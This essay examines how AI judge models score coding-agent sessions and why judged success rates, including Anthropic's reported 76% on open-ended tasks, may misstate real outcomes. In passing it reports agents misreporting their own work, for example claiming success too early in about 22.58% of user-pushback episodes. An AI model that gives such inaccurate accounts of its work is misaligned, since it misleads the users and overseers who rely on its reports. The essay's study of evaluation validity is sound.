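# Using AI judges to score AI agent sessions: self-grading and the validity of model-based success rates

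## Agent sessions, model judges and how a judge's accuracy is described

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act inside a software project. It can search and edit files, run commands and read the output, often taking many steps before a person looks at the result. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. The companies that make these agents and the people who pay for them want to know how often the agents succeed, but in everyday use nobody records whether each task succeeded. Some developers therefore use a second model, called a judge, to read the record of each piece of work and return a verdict. In one prominent example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June 2026 that Claude Code had a 76% success rate on the most open-ended tasks, with a Claude model as the judge.

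### One session

Suppose a developer maintains a small web application for invoices, and the button that should download the invoices as a spreadsheet does nothing when clicked. She opens a coding agent and types, "The export button isn't working, please fix it."

The agent searches the project, opens the file that defines the button and finds that the button calls a function that somebody renamed the week before. It corrects the name, runs the project's 42 automated tests, all of which pass, and reports that the export works again. When the developer clicks the button, the file that downloads contains only the 25 invoices visible on the first page. "I need all of them, not just the first page," she writes. The agent changes the function to fetch every invoice, runs the 42 tests again and commits the change (saves it to the project's history). It reports that the export is now complete, and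 the developer sends no further messages.

Everything from her first request to the last message or action is one session. The transcript is the stored record of its messages, commands, outputs and edits. Her second message is a correction, meaning a message or action in which a user fixes, redirects or takes over the agent's work. None of the 42 tests covers the export, so passing them is weak evidence that the export works. Her silence at the end could mean that she was content, or that she gave up and wrote the function herself.

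The transcript of an agent session can differ from the session's result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world once the agent has stopped. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

Real sessions vary widely in size. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of Claude Code use, found that the typical session had about four turns (one user message and the work that follows it), and that each message led to around ten actions on average. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish them. Those sessions contain more than 229,000 user messages and 2 million agent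 actions, or roughly 13 messages and 110 actions per session.

### Why developers turn to judges

Benchmarks are easy to grade because somebody has prepared the grading in advance. SWE-bench, a standard test of coding agents, pairs real bug reports with tests that a correct fix must pass. The invoice developer made her request in one sentence, and nobody ever wrote a test for it.

The number of sessions is the next obstacle. Anthropic's study of expertise covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, and the researchers could not ask those people whether they had got what they wanted. At ten minutes a session, one person would need about 67,000 hours, or more than thirty working years, to read them all. Anthropic also warns that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth for checking a model.

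Privacy is another good reason to use a model as the judge. *Clio* (2024), on Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations without exposing them, relies on a privacy policy that permits the study of aggregated and anonymised use. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude generated the classifications, and the researchers acknowledge that they "cannot manually inspect the underlying data". The rule that keeps staff from reading the transcripts also removes the most direct way to check whether the model classified them correctly.

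### From a transcript to a rate

Researchers must decide how much of a session the judge will see. The SWE-chat judge receives the conversation, a summary of the agent's actions by type, and the descriptions of any commits, but not the full output of every command. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a model to find episodes of trouble in 20,574 real sessions. They kept every user message whole but cut the middle out of long agent turns, allowing 5,000 characters per turn in short sessions and as few as 500 in very long ones.

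The judge receives the transcript and a set of instructions, which usually include a rubric, a written scale that ties scores to descriptions. Baumann and colleagues print their rubric in full. The judge considers whether the agent met each request, how the session ended, how efficiently the agent worked, whether the code looks sound, and how much the user had to struggle, then gives a score from 0 to 100. A score of 90 or more requires that the agent resolved every request and that the user's last messages suggest satisfaction or a natural close. A score from 70 to 89 means the session met the main goal but left minor issues. The invoice session could land in either band, depending on how the judge interprets the developer's silence, and could fall to the fifties or sixties if the judge suspects that the file is still incomplete.

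The judge returns its verdict in a fixed form, in this case a number and a few sentences of reasons. Other judges choose from a short list. The one in Anthropic's expertise study had four options (succeeded, partially succeeded, failed, no clear goal). Anthropic's engineering guide recommends including an explicit option such as "Unknown", so that a judge with too little information does not have to invent an answer. It also suggests grading each dimension of a task with a separate judge.

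A success rate depends on several choices about how session scores are aggregated. One is the score a session needs to count as a success. In SWE-chat, 87.5% of sessions scored 50 or more and the mean score was 73.2, but a higher threshold would give a lower success rate from the same scores. Another choice is which sessions are counted. SWE-chat has no log of a session if the programmer threw away everything the agent wrote. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if such sessions made up 10% of the total and scored zero, the mean would drop to 65.9; at 20% it would be 58.6. The sampling method matters too. *Clio* describes two ways of sampling conversations. Picking them at random gives each the same weight, while picking individual model replies and tracing them back to their conversations favours long ones. If long sessions fail more often, the two methods will produce different rates from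 the same traffic.

A success rate needs a verdict on each session taken alone, but many published judge results instead compare two outputs. Yu's survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) lists both methods as common, along with checklists that break a task into small criteria. Comparisons yield a win rate, which depends on the opponent. In *When AI builds itself*, for example, a separate Claude compared next steps proposed by models with those that human researchers had taken. At 129 moments chosen because the human had taken a detour, the best model won 64% of the time. At 127 moments where the human's move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. Neither number is the share of suggestions that would have worked, because a judge can correctly prefer one suggestion to another even when both would fail.

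The judges described so far only read. A judge with access to the project could start the invoice application, click the button and count the rows. Some evaluators build judges that run code.

### How far the judge stands from the agent

The agent's own report is the closest thing to a verdict in any transcript, but it is unreliable. Tang and colleagues found 16,118 episodes in which a developer pushed back against an agent. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent misreported its own work, for example by claiming success too early. The percentage applies to these episodes, not to all sessions. The first "it works again" in the invoice session was a misreport of this kind.

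The same model in a fresh context is a step further removed from the agent. The agent's developer opens a new conversation, pastes in the transcript and asks for a verdict. This copy has not spent an hour on the task or made earlier claims that could bias its verdict. But it has the same training, so it lacks any knowledge about exporting data that the agent never learned.

The judge can also be another model of the same family, such as a smaller or newer Claude grading a larger or older one. The two models have different weights, the numbers learned in training, but they come from one company and probably share much of their training data and methods. Here, "self-grading" means grading by either a fresh copy of the same model or another model in its family.

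A judge is most separate from the model it scores when it comes from another developer. In one of the two large studies of real sessions, SWE-chat, the success judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6. About 69% of the sessions came from Claude Code, so most of the judge's scores are self-grading and most of the rest are not. In the other, Tang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to judge a collection that included an earlier release of SWE-chat, in which Claude models had written 94.9% of the responses whose model was on record. Neither team set out to test the effect of separation. Baumann and colleagues chose Sonnet for SWE-chat because its scores were the closest to those of human readers among the models they tried on this task.

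### Verdict against truth

Suppose we know the true outcome of each of 1,000 sessions: 700 succeeded and 300 failed. A judge reads all of them, and its verdicts fall into four cells.

| | Truly succeeded | Truly failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 630 | 90 (false passes) | 720 |
| Judge fails | 70 (false fails) | 210 | 280 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

A false pass is a failed session that the judge scores as a success. For example, the invoice file still stops at 25 rows, but the judge relied on the agent's last message. A false fail is a good fix that the judge scores as a failure, perhaps because it interpreted the developer's silence as frustration.

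Sensitivity is the share of truly successful sessions that the judge passes, here 630 of 700, or 90%. Specificity is the share of truly failed sessions that the judge fails, here 210 of 300, or 70%. One can be high while the other is low, since a judge that passed every session would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

The reported success rate is 72%, against a true rate of 70%. That looks excellent, yet 160 of the 1,000 verdicts are wrong, and one passed session in eight was really a failure. The rate comes out nearly right because the false passes and false fails nearly cancel. In general:

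reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The cancellation depends on the mix of successes and failures. If the same judge scores 1,000 harder sessions, of which only 300 succeeded, it will pass 270 of the successes and 210 of the 700 failures, reporting a 48% success rate when the true rate is 30%. A judge that is almost exact on easy work can therefore greatly overstate success on hard work even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, though they may well change too. This also distorts trends. If agents improved from 30% to 70% on some kind of task, this judge would show a rise from 48% to 72%, a gain of 24 percentage points instead of 40.

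### Agreement, chance and what a score measures

Studies of judges often report only the judge's rate of agreement with a human, which is 84% in the first table (840 of 1,000 cases). But a judge that passed every session without reading it would be right in 70% of cases, because 70% of the sessions succeeded.

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement to expect by chance, and divides by the most that anyone could gain over chance:

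κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

The judge passes 72% of sessions, and 70% truly succeeded. If the judge's labels were independent of the true outcomes, both would be "success" in 0.72 × 0.70 = 50.4% of sessions and both "failure" in 0.28 × 0.30 = 8.4%, giving a chance agreement of 58.8%. The observed agreement is 84%, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.588) / (1 − 0.588), or about 0.61. The judge that passes every session has a kappa of zero.

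Kappa can be low even when labellers rarely disagree, if most cases fall into one category. Two human readers in the SWE-chat study agreed on 85 of 90 messages (94.4%) when deciding whether a user was pushing back, which gave a kappa of 0.888. If two readers of 100 sessions both pass 92, both fail 2, and each fail 3 that the other passes, they agree in 94% of cases, almost the same rate. But because each passes 95 sessions, they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so kappa is only about 0.37. Tang and colleagues reported plain agreement for this reason. Their judge's accuracy against expert labels averaged 0.82, ranging from 0.96 on whether an episode was resolved to 0.64 on how severe the damage was. Where a study can print the whole two-by-two table, the table is more useful than either agreement or kappa alone.

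None of these figures by itself distinguishes reliability from validity. Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same answer when repeated, and validity is how well it tracks what it is supposed to measure. A judge that passed every session ending in a commit would be perfectly reliable, but it would pass the invoice session every time, whether or not the file was complete. Tang and colleagues ran their judge at temperature 0, a setting that reduces randomness in a model's output. This can make a judge more reliable, but it doesn't correct a judge that is consistently wrong.

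Human labels need the same scrutiny. When two people independently scored 90 SWE-chat sessions from 0 to 100, their intraclass correlation, a measure of absolute agreement on which identical scores give 1, was 0.503. The chosen judge reached 0.60 against the human standard, which doesn't show that it scored more accurately than the people, because that standard was mostly the average of their two scores and an average is less noisy than either person's scores alone. The standard was also built from session records, so an agent's unfounded claim that the export was complete could have misled both the people and the judge, and their shared error would have raised the judge's agreement score.

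## What "success without corrections" counts

The 76% figure comes from a line graph in *When AI builds itself*. The graph shows how often Anthropic's internal Claude Code sessions succeeded on four kinds of task (trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended) with six models, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.7. The only definition of success is in the caption, which says that a Claude judge counts a session as successful if the agent "clearly succeeded at the user's tasks without requiring corrections". On the most open-ended tasks, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, so it started at about 26%.

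An open-ended task here is a problem with no clear specification, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one environment setting at a time until it found the debugging flag that triggered the crash, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this took about two hours and would normally take two to three days.

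Anthropic uses the graph to support a claim about code quality. It says good code has to work, and another engineer has to be able to understand it and build on it. The company says the evidence is clear that Claude's code works, because for a year its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often, even on the hardest tasks. It presents the rising success rates as the proof but does not plot the corrections themselves. Its one caveat is that changes in workloads can cause short-term fluctuations.

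The definition is easily omitted when others report the results. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reproduced the graph and described it as a "solve rate" on open-ended problems, without mentioning the judge or the condition about corrections. That term suggests the problems had reference answers to grade against, which these sessions did not have.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

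Anthropic does not name the Claude model that acted as judge, or say whether the same model scored all six months. It has not published the judge's prompt or error rates alongside the graph, and it reports no comparison with human readers for this measure. The report's one check for judge bias applies to a different test, the comparison of research next steps. Anthropic also gives no session counts. The 95% margin of sampling error on the 76% figure would be about 12 percentage points either way with 50 sessions, and about 1.2 with 5,000.

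The June report also doesn't explain who sorted the tasks into tiers, but it was probably a Claude model. In a footnote to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026, Anthropic explained that Claude had sorted internal Claude Code sessions into four categories of complexity and judged whether each task succeeded. The success rate in the hardest category doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The setting, the four levels and the use of Claude as judge all match the June report, so this is likely the same measure or its predecessor. The footnote doesn't mention corrections in defining success, though, and Anthropic may have tightened the definition between February and June.

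Later releases report other quantities instead of session success rates. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports three measures: the share of the company's AI research that AI performs, how well people and monitoring systems oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the research measure draws on internal work records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. That risk applies equally to the June graph.

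Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such metrics from within the company, but it is uncertain whether the public will learn more as a result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had wide access to Anthropic's internal data in the autumn. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says public knowledge of this subject depends almost wholly on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

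The most detailed contrary evidence came from a customer, AMD's director of AI, Stella Laurenzo. She analyzed more than 6,800 coding sessions and found that Claude Code had become worse at complex engineering since about February 2026, according to TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'*. Anthropic's graph rises over those months. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), Anthropic traced such complaints to three changes in its products. On March 4 it lowered the default amount of reasoning, on March 26 it introduced a bug that repeatedly erased the agent's earlier reasoning, and on April 16 it added an instruction to write less. It had reversed or fixed all three by April 20.

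Both accounts can be true. Laurenzo's team used the product Anthropic sells. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* explains that Anthropic's staff partly used internal test builds. The graph also includes a period when they had internal access to a model called Mythos Preview. The 76% therefore describes people who build Claude, working with their own tools on their own code, so a customer has little reason to expect the same rate.

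### Two conditions in one number

A session counts only if the agent met the user's goal without requiring a correction. The remaining 24% of open-ended sessions therefore include both outright failures and sessions that succeeded after a correction. They presumably also include sessions in which the judge could not tell whether the agent succeeded, because the definition requires that it "clearly" did.

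The developer's second message should prevent the invoice session from counting as a success without corrections, even if the final file is perfect. The SWE-chat judge could still give the session a high mark because its rubric doesn't require that there be no corrections.

The condition about corrections matters more if corrections often rescue sessions. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* summarises an older Anthropic report in which Claude rated the success of one million chat conversations and one million transcripts from its API, the interface through which other software sends requests to the model. On the API, the estimated success rate fell to 50% for tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. In chat, it would not fall to 50% until about 19 hours. The researchers attribute the gap to users being able to correct the model during a conversation. People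 probably bring different tasks to chat, so corrections may not explain the whole gap. It still suggests that many long tasks succeed only because a user corrected the model, and the June definition does not count those as successes.

The word "requiring" is also ambiguous. A session may require a correction that it never receives, for example because the user does not notice the fault. A strict judge would fail that session because the work needed fixing, while a judge that only looks for corrective messages would pass it. Without the prompt, nobody outside Anthropic can tell which kind of judge produced the 76%.

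### Hard cases

Variations on the invoice session show how far the recorded result can drift from the truth.

Suppose first that the developer has only 20 invoices. The agent's first fix exports only the first page, but all 20 appear in the file, so she thanks the agent and leaves. The metric records a success, although the button is still broken and will leave out an invoice once she has 26. Bugs like this are common. Leth (2026), in *The model will tell you it worked when it didn’t*, describes a feature on his website that notifies search engines when a page has changed. It reported the number of pages it had tried to submit as the number submitted, while the search service was rejecting every one. Leth discovered this while looking for something else. He then found in his notes that three features had shipped that quarter with the same defect: they reported success that no one had verified.

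Now suppose she opens the file, sees only 25 of her several hundred invoices, closes the agent without replying and writes the function herself. The transcript ends with passing tests and a confident report from the agent, so a judge will probably record a success, although the agent failed. A judge could treat abrupt endings as failures, but it would then mark some successful sessions as failures. When Anthropic had Claude classify why customers interrupt Claude Code, 7% of interruptions came from users who had received enough help to continue alone, and another 7% from users who wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or committing the code.

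If the developer accepts the work and repairs it the next morning in her own editor, the metric still counts the session as a success, even though the agent did only part of the job and she finished it. The judge would have counted it against the agent if she had taken over during the session. Verified success, which also requires hard evidence such as a passing test, would not catch this either, since none of the 42 tests covers the export.

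Users also change their minds. For example, the agent delivers a complete spreadsheet as requested, and the developer then decides that her accountant would prefer a PDF. The agent made no mistake, but her new message redirects it, and Anthropic lists redirecting alongside correcting and taking over. A literal judge would therefore record a failure, while a more careful one would treat the message as a new request and pass the session if the PDF is also right. In the same classification of interruptions, Claude attributed 5% to changed requirements and 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections. The larger category combines missing context, which may be the user's omission, with corrections, which usually point to an agent error.

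The metric most undervalues good results that follow one useful hint. Suppose the engineer with the crashing training jobs had watched Claude study the network for ten minutes and then typed, "Look at the environment settings first," and Claude had then found the flag. The company would still have saved more than two days of work, but by the strict definition the session would fall outside the 76%, alongside sessions in which Claude found nothing.

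The last case is a developer who, after months of good results, has stopped checking. She approves everything, never opens the exported file and starts a new session for each job. Her sessions contain no corrections and the agent's reports are confident, so the metric counts them as successes. Some of them are, but the proportion could be the same as when she checked every file and corrected one in three.

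Undetected bugs, silent exits, later repairs and unchecked work push the recorded rate above the share of goals met, while changes of mind and useful hints push it below. So we can't tell from the definition alone whether 76% overestimates or underestimates how often staff got what they wanted. To interpret the 50-point rise, we would need to know which of these cases became more or less common over the six months.

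### From fewer corrections to better work

Anthropic's step from fewer corrections to working code relies on three premises:

1. Staff really did correct Claude less often, and the judge's verdicts reflect that.
2. Staff noticed faults, and responded to them within the session, as reliably as before.
3. The tasks were as hard as before, and the requests no clearer.

If all three hold, a fall in corrections means a fall in faults. Each is open to doubt, though not to the same degree.

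The evidence that corrections fell is reasonably good. Anthropic's staff would know if they were still struggling with the agent every day, and interventions per session dropped from 5.4 to 3.3. But that drop ran from August to December 2025, so it covers only the beginning of the six months in question. An intervention may also have nothing to do with quality. Among Claude Code's customers, 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A faster product would reduce interventions even if the code stayed the same.

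It is more doubtful that staff kept noticing faults, because trust grows with use. Anthropic found that newer customers let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while customers with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew smoothly across model releases, whereas better models alone would probably have caused a jump at each release. Anthropic names growing trust as one likely factor.

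In the same study, experienced customers interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new ones. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring, which is reasonable and suggests that experienced customers aren't simply complacent. But interruptions only catch faults that are visible while the agent is working, so customers wouldn't notice that a file stops at row 25 until they opened it.

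Code review after the session has also changed. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes human code review as a new bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it enters the codebase. When the company ran that reviewer over old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is a useful gain, because human engineers had missed those bugs, but about two thirds would still have got through. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code's own code and that, by the team's account, nobody keeps a complete mental model of it. An engineer who doesn't know how a program is supposed to fit together is less likely to notice that a change is wrong.

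A little arithmetic shows how much a loss of attention could do. Let f be the share of sessions with faultless work and n the share of faulty sessions in which the user notices the fault and corrects it. If the judge misses every fault that the user misses, then

recorded success = f + (1 − f) × (1 − n)

If an agent does faultless work in 60% of sessions and users catch three quarters of the faulty ones, the recorded success rate is 70%. If users later catch only a quarter, the rate rises to 90% even though the agent's work hasn't changed. A judge that independently caught half of the faults users missed would reduce this false gain from 20 points to 10.

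The same formula limits how much of the rise inattention can explain. For the recorded rate to rise by 50 points while f stays fixed, n has to fall by at least 50 points. If the rate started at 26%, for instance, staff might have gone from catching every fault to catching fewer than a third of them in six months, while the judge caught none of the faults they missed. Anthropic's engineers depend on this code to train and run their models, so that many missed faults would probably have shown up as broken systems. Inattention could well explain part of the rise, but it is hard to believe that it explains most of it.

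The premise that tasks and requests are comparable is also questionable. Anthropic reports that its staff now use Claude for work that would not otherwise have happened, such as exploratory tools and long-deferred cleanup. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view of Anthropic's figures on code output, says people at METR also generate a lot of code they would never have written by hand, for example to diagram all the dependencies between the tasks in a project. People have little reason to correct such work closely, because not much depends on it.

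Users also learn to write better requests. An engineer who once typed "fix the crash" learns to attach the error log and name the file she suspects. She then interrupts less often to supply missing context, so more of her sessions succeed without a correction because she has become better at delegating. The agent can also reduce corrections by asking questions first. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Answers to these questions don't count as corrections, so a model that asks more of them will receive fewer corrections, though asking well is a different skill from writing code that works.

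Some evidence of improvement does not depend on users, so their trust in the model can't inflate it. With each new model, Anthropic runs a test in which Claude must speed up a piece of training code that still has to pass the same correctness checks. The average speedup rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Unlike an open-ended problem, the test has a fixed goal and an automatic score, so it can't confirm the 76%. But it makes it likely that better models account for a good part of the 50 points, though nobody can yet say how much.

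### Corrections as a cost

The graph's drop in corrections would be worth reporting even if it didn't show that the code works, because corrections take time. For each one, the developer has to open the file, see what is wrong, explain it and wait for another attempt. If each correction takes five minutes, the fall from 5.4 to 3.3 per session saves more than ten minutes, whether the cause is a better model, a faster product or a clearer request. For someone deciding how many agents one engineer can supervise, the number of corrections may be more useful than a judgment of whether the code works.

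The argument holds unless the correction has only been postponed. If the developer stops checking and a customer finds the fault months later, the session appears to have saved work, but the total work has increased because somebody must trace the problem through all the changes made since. The saving is real only if later repairs have not grown to match it, and checking this requires following the code after the session ends.

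A success rate also gives only a rough measure of how much correcting users have to do. An agent that goes from ten corrections on a hard problem to one spares its user most of the trouble, but the session still doesn't count as a success, whereas going from one correction to none turns it into a success. Publishing the number and kind of corrections per session in each tier would show these reductions directly.

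### When the mix of tasks changes

Anthropic's own caveat concerns workloads. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. If half the tasks are easy, its total success rate is

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%

If people start to use the agent for more small jobs, so that 80% of the tasks are easy, the total becomes

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%

The rate has gone up by 12 points, though the agent is no better at anything. The rate can also fall while the agent gets better. If the agent improves to 95% on easy tasks and 60% on hard ones, but its users grow more ambitious and make 80% of their requests hard, the overall rate drops from 70% to 67%.

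The size of the effect depends on the gap in success rates between easy and hard tasks, and real gaps can be smaller than 40 points. In the API transcripts that The Decoder summarised, success was about 60% on tasks of less than an hour and about 45% on tasks of more than five hours. Moving from an even split between these groups to 80% short tasks and 20% long ones would raise the overall success rate by only 4.5 points.

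The mix of work at Anthropic may have changed. Kwa modeled the company's eightfold increase in code per person by assuming that AI speeds up low-stakes code far more than high-stakes code. In one of his scenarios, half of all coding time before AI went to low-stakes code, and AI now makes that work about 23 times faster and high-stakes work about 3 times faster. His formulas then imply that low-stakes code has grown from half of all lines to about three quarters. The model measures lines of code while the graph measures sessions, its inputs are assumptions, and low-stakes work is not always easy. Still, a shift that large would substantially affect a single success rate for all work.

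Anthropic avoided the simplest version of this problem by plotting a separate line for each tier. In the example, the lines would stay at 90% and 50% through the shift, so a reader would know that the agent had not changed. A single number is also possible if every period's tier rates are applied to the same mix of tiers, which would keep the example at 70%.

But a tier contains a mix too. If the agent succeeds on 80% of the easier problems in the open-ended tier and 20% of the harder ones, the tier's success rate is 26% when a tenth of its problems are easier and 44% when four tenths are. That is a gain of 18 points without any improvement in the agent. To reach 76% this way, easier problems would have to make up about 93% of the tier, which would mean staff had almost stopped bringing harder ones. Drift within the tier could therefore plausibly add ten or twenty points, but it is a poor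 explanation for all fifty. In its caveat, the company mentions only short-term fluctuations, whereas this drift would be slow and look like a trend.

Tier success rates can also change because the judge sorts sessions differently. Suppose the substantial tier has 80 sessions with a 90% success rate and 20 harder ones with a 50% rate, for 82% overall, while the open-ended tier has 100 sessions with a 26% rate. If a new version of the judge classifies the 20 harder sessions as open-ended, the substantial tier's rate rises to 90% and the open-ended tier's to 30%, even though no session's outcome has changed.

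If the model that assigns the tier reads the whole transcript, as the February footnote suggests it may, its judgment of difficulty could also depend partly on the outcome. The same job looks hard in hindsight if it took three hours and six corrections, and routine if it went smoothly in ten minutes. Each tier's success rate would then depend on how the sessions happened to go as well as on what the users asked for. Assigning the tier from the user's first message alone would remove that dependence, but it would misjudge some tasks that turn out to be harder than they sound.

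## Judged success, verified success and whether the work was any good

The invoice developer's session can produce three kinds of evidence about whether the agent did its job. A judge can read the transcript and give an opinion. The transcript also contains concrete signs of success, such as the 42 passing tests and the commit. Later, her accountant opens the spreadsheet and finds out whether every invoice is there.

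Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions combined an AI judge's opinion with hard signs of success. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not follow the code afterwards and does not know whether people used it or threw it away. Other researchers have studied what happens to such code, and their results are a reason to be careful with hard signs as well as with judges' opinions.

### How Anthropic defined verified success

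The study covers interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and excludes automated use, in which a script calls Claude Code and no person takes part. No researcher read individual transcripts. Nearly all the data comes from classifiers, which are prompts with one question about a transcript for a model to answer. The model was Claude Sonnet 4.6 unless Anthropic noted otherwise.

Three of the classifiers assess success. The judge described earlier classes each session as a success, a partial success, a failure or having no clear goal. Anthropic set aside the 7.7% of sessions with no clear goal. The second classifier scores evidence of success that somebody could check: passing test suites, explicit approval from the user, and commits or pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project) that match the work. Its scale starts at no signal, then goes from 1 (a weak signal) to 5 (several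 hard signals). The third scores evidence of failure, such as errors, failed tests, repeated attempts and complaints.

A session is a verified success if the judge's verdict is that the person succeeded and the transcript contains at least one hard sign. This rule doesn't use the failure score, so a session can go badly for an hour and still count as a verified success.

The invoice session would easily qualify, even with half the invoices missing, as long as the judge believed the agent's last message. Here the same model gives the verdict and decides whether a commit matches the work, although the word "verified" suggests an independent check.

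Anthropic used these measures to test whether people who know more about a task get more out of the agent. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's skill at that task on a five-level scale from novice to expert. The rates below compare sessions of the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of occupation. A session "hit trouble" if its failure score was above 3, and a troubled session was "abandoned" if the judge called it a failure and it produced no code.

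| | Rated novice | Rated higher |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Novices at least partly succeeded in 77% of sessions, but only 15% were verified successes. The 62-point gap includes both sessions that only partly succeeded and sessions that fully succeeded but left no hard evidence, and the two rates alone can't show how many there were of each.

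Anthropic checked its classifiers against telemetry, the data that Claude Code records automatically. More than 90% of the sessions classified as creating or modifying code did show code changes. This is good evidence that the model can identify the kind of work in a session, but weak evidence that it can identify success, since a bad fix also changes code. Anthropic also compared the classifiers with what it calls a strong reference model. In the study's main text, it reports only that they agree "on the majority of sessions", which could mean 55% or 95%. Even 95% agreement would not rule out that both models' classifications relied on the same unfounded claim by the agent.

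### Why an unverified session is not a failed one

Many sessions produce no code to verify. About 14% of those in the study consisted of planning or exploring, and another 13% produced analysis or prose. If a developer asks how an old payment system works, reads a clear answer and closes the window, she has what she needed. But she has nothing to commit or test, so the session counts as verified only if she says the answer helped.

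Sessions that produce code leave more signs, but not many more. People in software-related occupations reached verified success in about 30% of all their sessions and 34% of those that produced code. For other occupations the rates were 26% and 29%. In the code-producing sessions, both groups reached at least partial success nearly 90% of the time. (Anthropic's chart of internal sessions, published the same month, has 76% for the hardest tasks, but it covers different users and doesn't require a hard sign.)

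The verified rate is the product of two quantities:

verified rate = judged success rate × share of judged successes with a hard sign

Experts can have twice the verified success rate of novices without succeeding twice as often. Suppose both groups succeed in 75% of their sessions, but a fifth of the novices' successes leave a hard sign and two fifths of the experts' do. The verified rates are then 15% and 30%. That is close to the difference Anthropic found, and in this example it comes entirely from habits. A novice may not know what a commit is, or may keep her project in a folder with no version history. Habits probably don't explain all of the real difference, because novices also do worse on the looser measure, which needs no hard sign.

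Anthropic found that managers had the highest verified success rate of the large occupational groups in code-producing sessions, slightly above software engineers. Perhaps managing people is good practice for directing an agent. Anthropic also suggests that managers may be more likely to say so when they get what they asked for, which would raise their rate because a user's thanks can change a session from a judged success to a verified one.

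Verified success also depends on the agent's habits. In the SWE-chat sessions, Baumann and colleagues found that the last thing an agent does before it replies is most often a command to git, the program that stores a project's history, or to GitHub, which hosts it. These commands typically commit or publish the work. A commit shows only that the agent treated the job as finished. If a new version of the agent commits or runs tests more readily, verified success will rise even if the work is no better. Anthropic reports that success rates rose over the seven months, and such a change in habits could explain some of the rise in the verified rate.

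Hard signs can be wrong, so the true success rate may be lower than the verified rate.

### One model, two ratings

The link between expertise and success is also open to shared-method bias, which occurs when one instrument measures both things being compared, so a single error can affect both measurements and make them look related. In this study, the ratings of how much the user knows and how well things went both come from a model reading the same transcript.

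Expertise and verified success overlap partly because of how they are defined. The expertise classifier rates users on how precisely they frame their directions, what they ask Claude to verify, and whether they correct Claude more often than it corrects them. A user who writes "run the full test suite before you commit" looks more expert because of that request. If Claude runs the tests and they pass, the request also produces a hard sign of success.

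The rest of the overlap comes from hindsight. The judge rates the user from the whole transcript, including how the session ended. "I need all of them, not just the first page" may look like an expert's correction if the next fix works, but like a vague request from someone who should have said so earlier if it doesn't.

A small error of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose expertise makes no difference, so that in 1,000 sessions, split evenly between experts and novices, both groups succeed 70% of the time. The judge mistakes a fifth of the successful novices for experts, because their sessions went well, and a fifth of the unsuccessful experts for novices. It therefore rates 540 users as experts, of whom 420 succeeded, and 460 as novices, of whom 280 succeeded. The apparent success rates are 78% for experts and 61% for novices. The judge's errors alone produce this 17-point gap, which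 is slightly larger than the 14 or 15 points that separate novices from higher-rated users on partial success.

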